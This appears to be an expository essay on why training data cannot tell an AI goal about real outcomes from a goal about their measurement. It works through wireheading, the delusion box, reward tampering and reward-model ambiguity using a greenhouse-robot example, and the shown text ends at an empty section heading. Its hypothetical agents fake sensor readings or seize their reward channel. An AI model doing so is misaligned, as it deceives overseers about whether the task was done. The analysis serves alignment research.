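# Why training data cannot tell a goal about outcomes from a goal about their measurement

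## Goals about the world and goals about its measurement

Reinforcement learning methods train a machine by scoring what it does. The designers want some outcome, such as a clean floor or a working computer program. An instrument or a judge reports on that outcome, and training changes the machine so that favourable reports become more frequent. The resulting machine may pursue the outcome or the favourable report. If outcome and report agreed in every training case, the data fit both possibilities equally well. The difference shows only when the machine can get a favourable report without producing the outcome.

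*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes the current form of the problem in language models. An automated grader scores the model's outputs. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended objective.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

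The system that acts is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each time step t the environment is in a *state* sₜ, which consists of all the facts that matter to the task. The agent usually receives only an *observation* oₜ, which may be partial or noisy, rather than the state itself. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, so the same image of a door could come from many different places. The agent then takes an *action* aₜ, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action.

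The agent acts according to a *policy* π, which assigns a probability π(aₜ | hₜ) to each action, given the history hₜ of observations and actions so far. Researchers call the whole setup a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), or just a Markov decision process when the observation reveals the state completely.

A *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given time onwards, Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps counts for 0.86. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. During training, the starting conditions, the current policy and the environment's dynamics determine the probability of each situation. This probability distribution is the *training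 distribution*, and the situations with positive probability form the *training support*.

Rewards come from an *evaluator*, the person or mechanism that judges the agent's behaviour. An evaluator rarely has direct access to the state either. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates the intended reward, which would encourage completion of the task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. The observed reward depends on a program that computes it and on some means of collecting sensory data for that program.

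Let m(s) be the *signal*, the reading or verdict that the state s produces. An *outcome goal* is a function f(s) of the state, and its value does not depend on what any instrument or judge reports. A *signal goal* has the form g(m(s)). It is also a function of the state, because the reading depends on the state, but it must give equal value to any two states that produce the same reading, however much they differ otherwise.

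Here, saying that a system has a goal means only that its choices tend to maximise the expected value of some such function. The goal is distinct from the reward function, which is part of the training set-up. Much of the older theory blurs this distinction because it studies idealised agents whose designers write in the objective by hand. A neural network acquires whatever goal it has through training, and Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can take actions that reliably earn high reward without representing reward.

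### The greenhouse robot

The running example is a robot that tends a greenhouse. Let W be 1 if the plants have water and 0 if not, and let M be 1 if the moisture sensor reads wet and 0 if it reads dry. The robot can water the plants, which uses 0.2 units of effort and supplies and sets both W and M to 1. It can do nothing, which uses no effort or supplies and leaves both at 0. It can also wet only the sensor, perhaps with a damp cloth, which uses 0.1 units and sets only M to 1. During training the robot cannot wet only the sensor, for example because the sensor is behind a panel.

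| Action | W | M | Cost | Value under the outcome goal (W − cost) | Value under the signal goal (M − cost) | Available in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water the plants | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Wet only the sensor | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | no |

In training, a robot with either goal waters the plants, for the same net value of 0.8. Once the panel comes off, the robot with the outcome goal keeps watering, while the robot with the signal goal reaches for the cloth. This is a *separating case*, a situation in which the signal does not match the outcome and the two goals lead to different actions.

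The penalty for each action matters as well as the panel. If wetting the sensor carried a penalty of 0.3, a robot with the signal goal would still water the plants, because watering would score 0.8 and wetting the sensor 0.7. An onlooker would then see no difference in behavior between the two goals, even with all three actions available.

### What a signal goal is not

A badly specified reward can reward the wrong thing even when every instrument works. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites a well-known case in which Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game. The agent learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, and it lost every race. The measurement was accurate, since the boat did hit the targets, but the reward formula was wrong. A grower who wants healthy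 seedlings but rewards a robot for wet soil has the same problem. If the robot pursues wet soil itself, it may drown the seedlings, and it will have an outcome goal that the grower would not have chosen.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats *wireheading*, the manipulation of the measurement itself, as a special case of reward hacking that needs a different remedy. It argues that a loophole in the formula calls for a better formula, but that preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal. Wireheading is not quite the same as a signal goal, because it is a behaviour, and a robot with a signal goal may never get past the panel to carry it out.

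A broken sensor is different from a signal goal. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. The short circuit is a fact about the wiring and doesn't show which goal the robot has. Suppose the greenhouse sensor jams on "wet". A robot with the outcome goal may leave the plants dry by mistake, but it will resume watering once it learns of the fault. A robot with the signal goal has a reason to stop watering once it learns of the fault, since M is now 1 whether or not it waters.

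A signal goal can also cause harm when the sensor works perfectly. The sensor under the damp cloth is wet and reads wet. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make this point about cameras in their 2021 paper. A picture held in front of the lens doesn't change the camera's relation to the full state, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The picture changes how the image relates to the features of the world that matter to the task, so they define tampering with a reward function's input in terms of those features.

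The 2017 paper describes all these errors with one formula. The observed reward in a state s is C(s, r), where r is the true reward and C is the way that state corrupts it. In most states C may return r unchanged, but in the shower it returns the maximum whatever r is. Everitt and colleagues then define two agents for the same environment, one that maximises expected true reward and one that maximises expected observed reward. Both agents face the same corruption, because it is a property of the environment, but they differ in whether their goal is the outcome or the signal.

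A goal about a measurement is most easily confused with the ordinary use of measurements as evidence. Suppose that on half of all nights rain comes in through the roof vents and waters the plants. A robot that has the outcome goal and cannot read the sensor does best by watering every morning, which gives a value of 0.8, compared with an average of 0.5 for doing nothing. If it can read the sensor first, it waters only on dry mornings and averages 0.9. An accurate reading therefore raises its average value by 0.1 a day. A wet reading has no value in itself, and wetting the sensor before reading it would lose this gain.

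Everitt and colleagues state the general rule in causal terms. If an observation can affect an agent's objective only through the agent's later actions, then the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative.

A model may also seek a favourable verdict as a means to another end. Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking terminal when a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake, and instrumental when it seeks approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding modification. Only terminal reward-seeking counts as a signal goal here.

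### The delusion box

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats with electrodes in the reward centres of their brains, which Olds and Milner described in 1954. The rats pressed a bar to send current through the wire and neglected to eat. A similar argument about machines was made before there was any detailed model. The reference entry *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with the claim that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an optimal but uncomputable learning agent, would find ways to control its own reward channel.

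Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gave the argument a precise setting. It splits the world into an inner environment and a *delusion box*, which all observations pass through before reaching the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary act in the inner environment and a program d for the box. If the inner environment emits an observation o, the agent receives d(o). Initially, the box leaves observations unchanged.

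Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents that differ in what they maximise. The agent that maximises reward has a clear incentive to use the box, because the reward is part of its observation and the box can set it to 1 permanently. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the existence of such a box, and r̄ the average reward that it expects without using one. Its expected reward is more than P if it uses the box and less than P·r̄ + (1 − P) if it doesn't, even if we assume that reward would be perfect in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly at lower values of P. If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is 2/3.

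An agent with a fixed target also uses the box, because Ring and Orseau defined its target as a condition on the sequence of observations. An agent that maximises correct predictions uses it too, because it can feed itself predictable observations. Only an agent that seeks knowledge about its environment has no lasting reason to use the box. Ring and Orseau write that the other three are "not inherently interested in the environment, but only in some inner value".

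Ring and Orseau offered these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems, and they assumed that exploration had already made the agent confident enough of the box for the argument to hold. Within those limits, the fixed-target case is the most instructive because it shows that removing the reward does not remove the problem. A target can sound like an outcome and still be a signal goal if it is defined only by what the agent observes.

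### Utility computed on a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that the problem was defining utility on observations. He proposed that the agent first infer a model of the environment from its history of actions and observations, then compute utility on the model. If h is the history, q the model and z a possible sequence of the model's hidden states, the utility of h is Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), summed over all z. Observations still affect utility through the probabilities of the hidden states.

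His first worked example has an environment of three true-or-false variables that follow a fixed cycle, with a 1 per cent chance at each step that one of them flips. The agent sees two of the variables and uses them to guess the third, scoring 1 for each correct guess. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite what it sees. If it does so, the random flips make its estimate of the hidden variable less and less reliable, and its expected score falls towards the 0.5 of a blind guess. An agent that has learned the right model predicts this and leaves its observations alone. The robot on the rainy nights has the same reason not to wet its sensor.

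Hibbard acknowledged that he argued from examples and did not prove the result for a broad class of agents. He also noted that in an environment without chance, an agent with an accurate model has no further need of observations and so no reason to keep them accurate. A more serious limit he acknowledged is that the designer has to describe the valued thing before the agent has learned its model, and the description may then match nothing in that model, or the wrong thing. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard added that an agent with a bad model can fail in simpler ways, just as a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

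*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) supports the central contrast. An agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility function depends only on the world's inner state, but it does if its utility function depends on the reward it receives. Everitt and colleagues add a condition to Hibbard's proposal that whatever computes the reward must be able to interpret the agent's beliefs. Otherwise, the agent can benefit by entering belief states that the reward computation misinterprets. These results describe what an agent with an outcome goal would do, but they don't explain how to produce such an agent by training on a signal.

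### Environmental goals

*Environmental goals*, Yudkowsky's entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, focuses on that difficulty. In his example, the designers want an apricot on a plate. The agent receives a camera image, and a human observer presses a reward button on seeing an apricot. This works as long as button presses coincide with real apricots, but fails if the agent can easily make fake apricots or take control of the button. *Stable Pointers to Value II* refers to a research agenda for advanced machine learning that defined the same problem and called it "generalizable environmental goals".

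Arbital also describes a toy problem with almost the same structure as the greenhouse. Variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is the outcome that the designers want. Training confines the agent's actions to a narrow range, where the variables from Eₘ₊₁ onwards stay at zero, so the reward equals E₁. Outside that range, some of these variables can take other values, and some of those values yield reward with less effort and without E₁. In the greenhouse, E₁ is W, the reward follows M, and the panel over the sensor keeps the variables from Eₘ₊₁ onwards at zero. Yudkowsky expected current training methods to produce an agent that switches to the easier way of getting reward as soon as it becomes available, but the entry describes the problem as untested.

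He also warned that training the agent not to interfere with its reward may not be enough. The agent might learn only to avoid interfering itself, and it could behave quite differently if somebody else interfered with the button. Suppose a leaking pipe wets the greenhouse sensor. A robot with the outcome goal would still water the plants, but a robot with a signal goal and a rule against touching the sensor would have no reason to. It would not have broken its rule, because the leak wet the sensor.

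### Sorting agents by what they value

A more recent scheme sorts agents by what they value. It starts from a *Cartesian world model*, which is a POMDP without its reward function and with the agent's internal states added. "Cartesian" refers to the assumption of a sharp boundary between agent and environment. An agent can value states of the environment, its own observations, its own internal states, its own actions, or a mixture of these. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips in existence values environmental states, while an agent that would happily live in a virtual reality values observations. A thermostat is harder to classify because its observations and internal states correspond one to one, so it can equally well be described as valuing either.

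Outcome goals are goals about environmental states, but not all signal goals are goals about observations. The moisture sensor is a device on a shelf, and a robot might pursue a wet reading on it without ever receiving that reading as input. In this scheme, such a robot values the state of the sensor, which is part of the environment. The same is true of a language model that pursues a grade stored in a file it never opens.

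Everitt and colleagues observe that the difference also affects behaviour. An agent that shares one stream of observations with its reward function corrupts its own information if it falsifies the stream, which restrains it somewhat. This restraint disappears when the reward function has a separate stream.

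## Why both goals fit the training data equally well

While the panel covers the greenhouse sensor, watering is worth 0.8 and doing nothing is worth 0 under either goal. If a grower grades thousands of such days, then by Bayes' rule the grades will support both goals equally.

### The argument from Bayes' rule

Let Rₒ be the reward function that expresses the outcome goal and Rₛ the one that expresses the signal goal. In the greenhouse these are W − cost and M − cost. A *transition* x consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. Suppose that Rₒ(x) = Rₛ(x) for every transition in the training support. A trajectory ξ recorded in training contains only such transitions, so it has the same return under both goals:

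Gₒ(ξ) = Σ γᵗRₒ(xₜ) = Σ γᵗRₛ(xₜ) = Gₛ(ξ)

Evaluators often give feedback by comparing two trajectories and labelling the better one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) uses the standard model of these labels, in which the evaluator prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ with probability σ(β(G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂))). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and a higher β means the evaluator makes fewer mistakes. The trajectories enter the formula only through their returns, G, so every label has the same probability under both goals.

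Let O be the hypothesis that the labels follow the outcome goal, S the hypothesis that they follow the signal goal, and D the whole data set. Multiplying the probabilities of all the labels gives P(D | O) = P(D | S). Bayes' rule then gives

P(O | D) / P(S | D) = [P(D | O) / P(D | S)] × [P(O) / P(S)] = P(O) / P(S).

The ratio of the two goals' posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their priors, however large the training dataset D is. The argument applies to any feedback whose probability depends on the goal only through the rewards or returns of recorded trajectories.

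With β = 1, the grower prefers a watered day to an idle one with probability σ(0.8) = 0.69 under either goal, so someone who initially thinks the outcome goal is three times as likely as the signal goal will still think so after a million labels. The labels do rule out other goals, such as a preference for dry soil, which makes both remaining goals more probable without changing their ratio.

A single comparison from outside the support would change the ratio. The grower prefers watering the plants to wetting only the sensor with probability σ(0.9) = 0.71 under the outcome goal and σ(−0.1) = 0.48 under the signal goal, so a label in favour of watering multiplies the ratio by 1.5. If such comparisons occur but are rare, the sample size matters.

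### Equal rewards, equal returns and equal optimal policies

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states the principle for any kind of data. It treats a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), even infinite data from that source cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂. How similar two goals must be to be indistinguishable therefore depends on what information the data contain.

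The proof above assumed that both goals give the same reward on every transition in the support. A weaker condition is that every policy that stays within the support has the same expected return under both goals. An even weaker condition requires only that the two goals have the same optimal policies. Each condition implies the next, but the converses are false.

If the sensor is slow, the two goals can give the same return even though their rewards differ at each step. Suppose that the robot makes one choice each day, the sensor responds one step later, and the day then ends. The discount factor is 0.9. The outcome goal values the arrival of water at 0.9, the signal goal values the later wet reading at 1, and watering still costs 0.2. Under the outcome goal, the robot receives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 at once and nothing afterwards. Under the signal goal, it receives −0.2 at once and 1 a step later,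 for a return of −0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.7.

A grower can separate these goals by comparing only the first step of each day, but not by comparing whole days. At the first step, watering scores higher than idling under the outcome goal and lower under the signal goal. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. The returns of all whole trajectories do not determine the reward on transitions that the agent cannot reach, and they do not rule out *potential shaping*, which moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing the total. Under the noise model above, comparisons of trajectory fragments determine the reward on every transition that the environment allows.

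Expected returns can also match when the returns of individual days do not. For example, a sensor might show 2 on half of all watered days and 0 on the other half. Watering then has the same average return of 0.8 under either goal. But a watered day with a reading of 0 has a return of 0.8 under the outcome goal and −0.2 under the signal goal, so labels on individual days could distinguish the two goals.

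Optimal policies can match even when returns differ. Suppose the robot has a third action available in training, misting, which carries a penalty of 0.1 and supplies half the water the plants need (W = 0.5), too little to register on the sensor (M = 0). Misting is worth 0.4 under the outcome goal and −0.1 under the signal goal. Watering is still the best action under both, so robots that always choose the best action behave identically. But a grower who compares misting with idling prefers misting with probability 0.60 under the outcome goal and 0.48 under the signal goal. A robot that sometimes makes mistakes could also reveal its goal, by misting more often than it idles under the outcome goal and less often under the signal goal.

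*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines two goals as ambiguous if their optimal policies match on every training distribution. This definition covers only optimal behaviour, so labels on suboptimal behaviour may fit one goal better than the other.

### Reward models, trained policies and observers

A *reward model* is a network that learns to predict an evaluator's preferences and then supplies the reward for training another model. Its loss is usually the average of −log P(label), so two reward models that assign the same returns to the training trajectories have the same loss. Lang and colleagues cite a theorem that if the evaluator sees the full state and the label model above is correct, unlimited comparisons fix the return of every possible state sequence, up to one constant added to all of them. A sequence is "possible" if a policy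 that tries every available action could produce it. While the panel is in place, no policy can produce a sequence with a damp cloth on the sensor, so the theorem does not cover those sequences.

Lang and colleagues also study an evaluator who sees only observations and judges each trajectory by its expected return, given a belief about what happened. If each state sequence produces one definite observation sequence, the standard algorithm learns G_obs, the return a trajectory appears to have to the evaluator. G is the outcome version of the return, and G_obs is the signal version. If the evaluator's beliefs are correct throughout training, the two functions agree on every training trajectory, so a reward model has the same loss whichever one it learns.

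*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with nearly the same accuracy on familiar data and found that they diverged on unfamiliar data. Pairs of models from different pretraining runs agreed less than pairs from the same run. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), combining several reward models reduces the problem but does not remove every exploitable error. These findings show that preference labels do not fully determine the reward, but they do not show that the models disagreed about outcomes and signals in particular.

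Reinforcement learning trains a policy on rewards rather than labels. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each update moves the parameters in the direction G(ξ)∇log π(ξ), where ∇log π(ξ) is the change that would make the agent's actions in ξ more probable. Suppose one programmer computes the rewards from Rₒ and another from Rₛ. They get the same numbers for every trajectory in the support, so if they start with the same network and random seed, they make the same updates and end up with the same network. The rewards therefore give a network that pursues the outcome no advantage over an equally successful one that pursues the signal.

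*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes the general situation, in which two settings of a network's parameters both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define a *training-compatible goal set* as the set of all reward functions under which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in each state it visited in training. In their example, the platform game CoinRun, the coin always lies at the end of the level during training, so the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that has acquired the wrong goal as maximising some other reward R′ everywhere, which looks like maximising the true reward R only in training.

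The same equation applies to an observer who infers a goal from behaviour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outlines the Bayesian version, which uses demonstrations to update a prior over reward functions. Its likelihood is a *softmax*, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e raised to β times the action's value. With only watering and idling available and β = 1, a robot with either goal waters with probability 0.69, so watching it leaves the prior ratio unchanged.

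Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply Bayesian inference of this kind to language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. They represent the reward as a weighted sum of features, start with a normal prior on each weight, and update on pairs of texts from an aligned model and a baseline. They then track whether the posterior narrows as they add data.

Posterior contraction can mislead, as the greenhouse example shows. Let the reward be aW + bM − cost, so that the outcome goal is a = 1, b = 0 and the signal goal is a = 0, b = 1. Comparisons between watering and idling depend only on a + b, so data can fix that sum near 1 but cannot change the distribution of a − b from the prior. With independent standard normal priors, the standard deviation of a starts at 1 and cannot fall below about 0.71, however many labels arrive. The overall volume of the posterior still shrinks steadily, because the sum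 becomes more certain.

The approximation that Bou and colleagues use can make this worse because it treats the weights as independent. After 1,000 comparisons in the greenhouse, such an approximation would put the standard deviation of a at about 0.07, a tenth of the correct figure. The second stage of their audit goes beyond the recorded data by inserting irrelevant keywords into prompts and checking whether the inferred reward becomes less certain, as it should. However, their main experiment used a toxicity classifier's score as the true reward, so it did not test whether the method can separate toxicity from the classifier's score.

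*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also defines a prior over reward functions and a likelihood for trajectories, but applies them to trajectories from a changed test environment. There, the observer may see the agent in a situation where the two goals lead to different behavior.

### The options that the agent considers

Two goals can fit the recorded data equally well even if agents with those goals would have produced different data. Suppose the panel is off, but a gardener steers the robot by remote control and always waters the plants. Every recorded transition has the same reward under both goals, so a reward model trained on the records cannot tell them apart. But a robot that had the signal goal and planned for itself would choose the cloth on the first day.

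A planner evaluates actions that it does not take, so identical behaviour is guaranteed only if the goals agree on every option it considers. They can still produce the same behaviour without full agreement if the same option comes first under both, as it did when wetting the sensor carried a penalty of 0.3. But an outsider who knows only that the goals agree on the chosen actions cannot rule out that a rejected option would come first under one of them.

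This also means that passing up an available action can be evidence about the robot's goal. Suppose the robot chooses its actions by the softmax rule with β = 1, and the observer knows the cloth is within reach. The robot waters with probability 0.54 if it has the outcome goal and 0.39 if it has the signal goal, so each morning of watering multiplies the ratio by about 1.4. With the panel in place, watering leaves the ratio unchanged. A record of the robot's actions therefore omits part of the evidence unless it also lists the available alternatives.

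The requirement extends to places that the agent never visits. Suppose the cloth is in a closed cupboard, opening the cupboard carries a penalty of c, and the day ends when the sensor reads wet. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route through the cupboard is worth 0.9 × 0.9 − c = 0.81 − c under the signal goal. If c is more than 0.01, a robot with either goal waters the plants and never opens the cupboard. If c is less than 0.01, the robot with the signal goal opens it. Skalse and colleagues prove for such cases that, when the data come from an optimal agent, the reward in unvisited states can vary widely, but the transitions into those states must offset any gains there. Otherwise, leaving the usual path would become optimal.

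This qualifies a step in Krakovna and Kramar's argument. They reason that permuting the rewards of unvisited states keeps a reward function in the training-compatible set, because the rewards received in training stay the same. If "highest expected reward" includes later rewards, this also requires that the agent could not have reached those states from the training states. Otherwise, a large reward in the cupboard would make opening it better than watering, even though no reward received in training had changed.

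### What the agent believes

An agent compares the options it believes it has, and its beliefs can be wrong. Suppose the panel is firmly fixed, but the robot assigns probability p to being able to pull it off. Pulling subtracts 0.05 from the value the robot gets. If the panel comes off, the robot can wet the sensor for a value of 0.9, and if it doesn't, the robot can still water for a value of 0.8. Under the signal goal, the expected value of pulling is 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p) − 0.05 = 0.75 + 0.1p, which exceeds the 0.8 from watering without pulling when p is greater than 0.5. A robot with the signal goal and p above 0.5 will pull at the panel until its failures lower p enough. A robot with the outcome goal will never pull, because pulling would only reduce its value from 0.8 to 0.75.

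The two goals give equal rewards for everything that can happen in this greenhouse, including the failed attempts. The robots behave differently because one of them expects a case where the goals give different rewards, and that case never occurs. Agreement on everything that can happen therefore guarantees identical behaviour only if the agents' beliefs lead them to compare options on which the goals agree.

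A system's correct beliefs about training do not fully determine how it will behave later. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximise a score Y, which also depends on the patient's blood pressure Z. The system correctly predicts the joint distribution of Y and Z under each treatment, but two different causal models both produce these predictions. The models favour different treatments for patients whose blood pressure a second drug fixes at Z = 1. Under one model, the average score is 0.2 with treatment 0 and 0.8 with treatment 1, so treatment 1 is better. Under the other, the averages are 0.8 and 0.4, so treatment 0 is better.

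The goal is the same in both cases. The models make different predictions about patients whose Z would not have been 1 without intervention, and the training data don't show how those patients respond when Z is fixed at 1. In the greenhouse, a surprising action after the panel comes off may therefore come from a mistaken belief about how the sensor works rather than from a signal goal. Even observers who know a system's goal may be unable to predict its choices. Bellot and colleagues can sometimes use the observed probabilities to rule out decisions, but in the medical example they can't rule out either treatment.

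### Equal loss and unequal networks

The argument from Bayes' rule compares how well two hypotheses fit the data, but two networks that fit equally well can still train differently. Consider a small reward model that computes pW + qrM, where p, q and r are trainable parameters. Suppose that its target is 1 on a watered day, when W = M = 1, and that costs enter separately. One version has p = 0.64 and q = r = 0, and a second has p = 0 and q = r = 0.8. Both output 0.64 and have the same loss, but their gradients differ. Raising p slightly raises the output at the same rate in both, while raising either q or r slightly raises it only in the second. The next training step therefore changes only p in the first version but all three parameters in the second.

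Networks with different internal structures can both reach zero loss. A network with p = 1 and qr = 0 fits every training case perfectly, and so does one with p = 0 and qr = 1. If the robot wets only the sensor, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Although their training loss is equal, the inductive bias of the training procedure can make one of them much more likely than the other.

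*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trained three neural networks to answer questions about images. They gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different visual clues. Because the method deliberately searched for models that used different features, the result shows that such alternatives exist in a realistic task, but not how often ordinary training would produce each one.

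## The missing cases: positivity and what data can separate

The greenhouse data can't separate the two goals because certain kinds of day are missing. Suppose the grower records 10,000 days of training and sorts them by whether the plants had water and whether the sensor read wet.

| | Sensor reads wet (M = 1) | Sensor reads dry (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plants have water (W = 1) | 6,000 days | 0 days |
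| Plants are dry (W = 0) | 0 days | 4,000 days |

The outcome goal and the signal goal disagree only in the two empty cells. A damp cloth or a leaking pipe would put a day in the lower left cell, and a sensor stuck on "dry" would put one in the upper right.

Epidemiologists face the same gap when they estimate the effect of a treatment that was not randomly assigned. If doctors give a drug to every patient over 70, their records contain no untreated patients of that age to compare with the treated ones. *Positivity* is the condition that rules this out. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, write it as Pr(A = a | Z = z) ≥ ε > 0, where A is the action, Z is the set of background variables and ε is some small number. For every combination of background variables, people must have some chance of taking the action and some chance of not taking it. In the greenhouse, positivity requires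 that wet and dry readings each have a non-zero probability on both watered and dry days, so that all four cells can occur.

### Impossible cases and unsampled cases

In a *structural* violation of positivity, a cell is empty because no case can fall into it. In a *chance* violation, such cases can occur but the sample contains none. The data may look the same either way. In an example from Zivich and colleagues, 15 people in a sample of 246 have the same values of two background variables, and all 15 took the action. The sample could come from a population in which people with these values always take the action, or from one in which 1 per cent of them do not. In the second population, 15 such people would all take the action with probability 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, although Zivich and colleagues call this case unlucky. Only background knowledge can show which population the sample came from.

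Collecting more data fixes only chance violations of positivity. A structural violation will not improve "even with an infinite sample size", according to *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023). If the panel stays on and nothing else can wet the sensor, the lower left cell will still be empty after another million days. But if a pipe leaks onto the sensor once in 10,000 days, a million days will include about 100 leaks.

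Whether a violation is structural also depends on where the data come from. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022) draws this distinction for data from several environments. Having too few environments from one country is a chance violation, which more sampling there can repair, but a difference between two countries can be structural. Similarly, a grower who adds fifty more greenhouses with panels gets a larger sample of the same two cells, while adding one greenhouse without a panel could do more to separate the goals.

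Zivich and colleagues list several responses to a structural violation. Researchers can narrow the population, which for the grower would mean asking only how the robot behaves while the panel is on. The grower can answer that question from the data, but wants to know what happens afterwards. Researchers can also accept a range of possible answers, or assume a mathematical form and extrapolate from the occupied cells. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) is stricter and holds that no statistical procedure can fix a structural violation. The two positions are closer than they seem, because an extrapolated answer for the empty cell depends on the assumed form, which can't be checked against data there.

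Flexible machine learning doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. In their example, Zivich and colleagues consider using a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate each person's probability of taking the action. If every final branch must hold at least ten people, the estimates are close to those of a simple formula. With a minimum of five, the forest can estimate a zero probability of not taking the action for the fifteen people, and estimating the effect then requires dividing by zero. The analyst must choose that minimum, and the empty cell contains no data to guide the choice.

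### Preference labels as responses to a treatment

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies causal inference to the labels that train reward models. The treatment is the prompt and the pair of answers that a person reads, and the response is the person's preference. A reward model has to predict people's preferences for pairs that nobody has labelled, so it needs the same kind of assumptions as a prediction about untreated patients.

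Their first assumption, *consistency*, is that the recorded label is the one the person would give to exactly that prompt and pair. It could fail if the label also depended on something outside the record, such as which answer came first on the screen. *Unconfoundedness* means that no hidden factor influences both the texts a person reads and the person's preferences. Suppose one grower cares about plants and works only in greenhouses with panels, while another cares about readings and works only in greenhouses without panels. Together their records may fill all four cells, but every label on a separating case comes from the second grower. A reward model that pools the labels would wrongly attribute the second grower's preferences to both.

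The third assumption, positivity, would require every possible prompt and pair of answers to have some chance of appearing. This is unrealistic for text, since almost all possible texts will never appear in any data set. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore suppose that a text affects the label only through a limited number of features, or *latent factors*, such as how truthful or how long it is. *Latent positivity* requires only that every combination of these factors have some chance of appearing. A model can then learn about a short, truthful answer from other short, truthful answers.

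When two factors are perfectly correlated, latent positivity fails and no amount of data can separate them. For example, if every truthful answer in the data is long and every untruthful one is short, a reader who values truth and a reader who values length choose the same answer from every pair. Even without perfect correlation, a reward model has to learn the factors from raw text, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that it may rely on length or formatting instead of the features that cause the preference.

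Researchers tested the effect of weak overlap using UltraFeedback, a public collection of language-model answers scored for several qualities. They varied how closely two factors were correlated in the training data and trained standard reward models on the resulting sets. Accuracy dropped significantly on test examples that broke the training correlation. The experiment concerns the statistical difficulty of learning when informative examples are rare, which is a near-violation of latent positivity, rather than the case in which such examples are impossible.

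Their case study uses HH-RLHF, a data set from the AI company Anthropic in which people judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The objective can affect the prompt as well as the label, because people testing for harmful answers tend to write provocative requests. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that overlap is likely to be especially limited in such data. There may be few ordinary requests judged for harmlessness and few provocative ones judged for helpfulness.

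The framework concerns features of texts, so applying latent positivity to an outcome and its signal is an inference from it. This is simple for the moisture sensor, since W and M are two features of the same day and the grower's label could depend on either. It is less simple when the signal is the evaluator's own verdict, because the verdict is the response to the treatment and can't also be one of the treatment's features. We must instead compare the outcome with whatever makes an answer look good to that evaluator. Latent positivity would then require that some good answers look bad and some bad answers look good.

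Asking evaluators for their reasons may help when collecting more labels doesn't. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) compared methods of learning rewards on simulated robot tasks, using 200 to 2,000 preference queries. The baseline methods improved only slightly with more data and soon stopped improving, which the paper attributes to their growing reliance on spurious features. The paper's own method also uses evaluators' short explanations of their preferences, and it remained effective when 75 per cent of the labels had no explanation attached.

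An evaluator's reasons can separate goals that labels can't, because the probability that the evaluator gives a particular reason depends on what they value and not only on the returns. A grower who writes "because the plants have water" gives evidence for the outcome goal even on a day when the sensor also reads wet. But the robot can use this evidence only if it already connects those words with water and not with the sensor reading. If it learned the words only in this greenhouse, where water and a wet reading always occur together, the reason is as ambiguous as the label.

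### A continuum of blended goals

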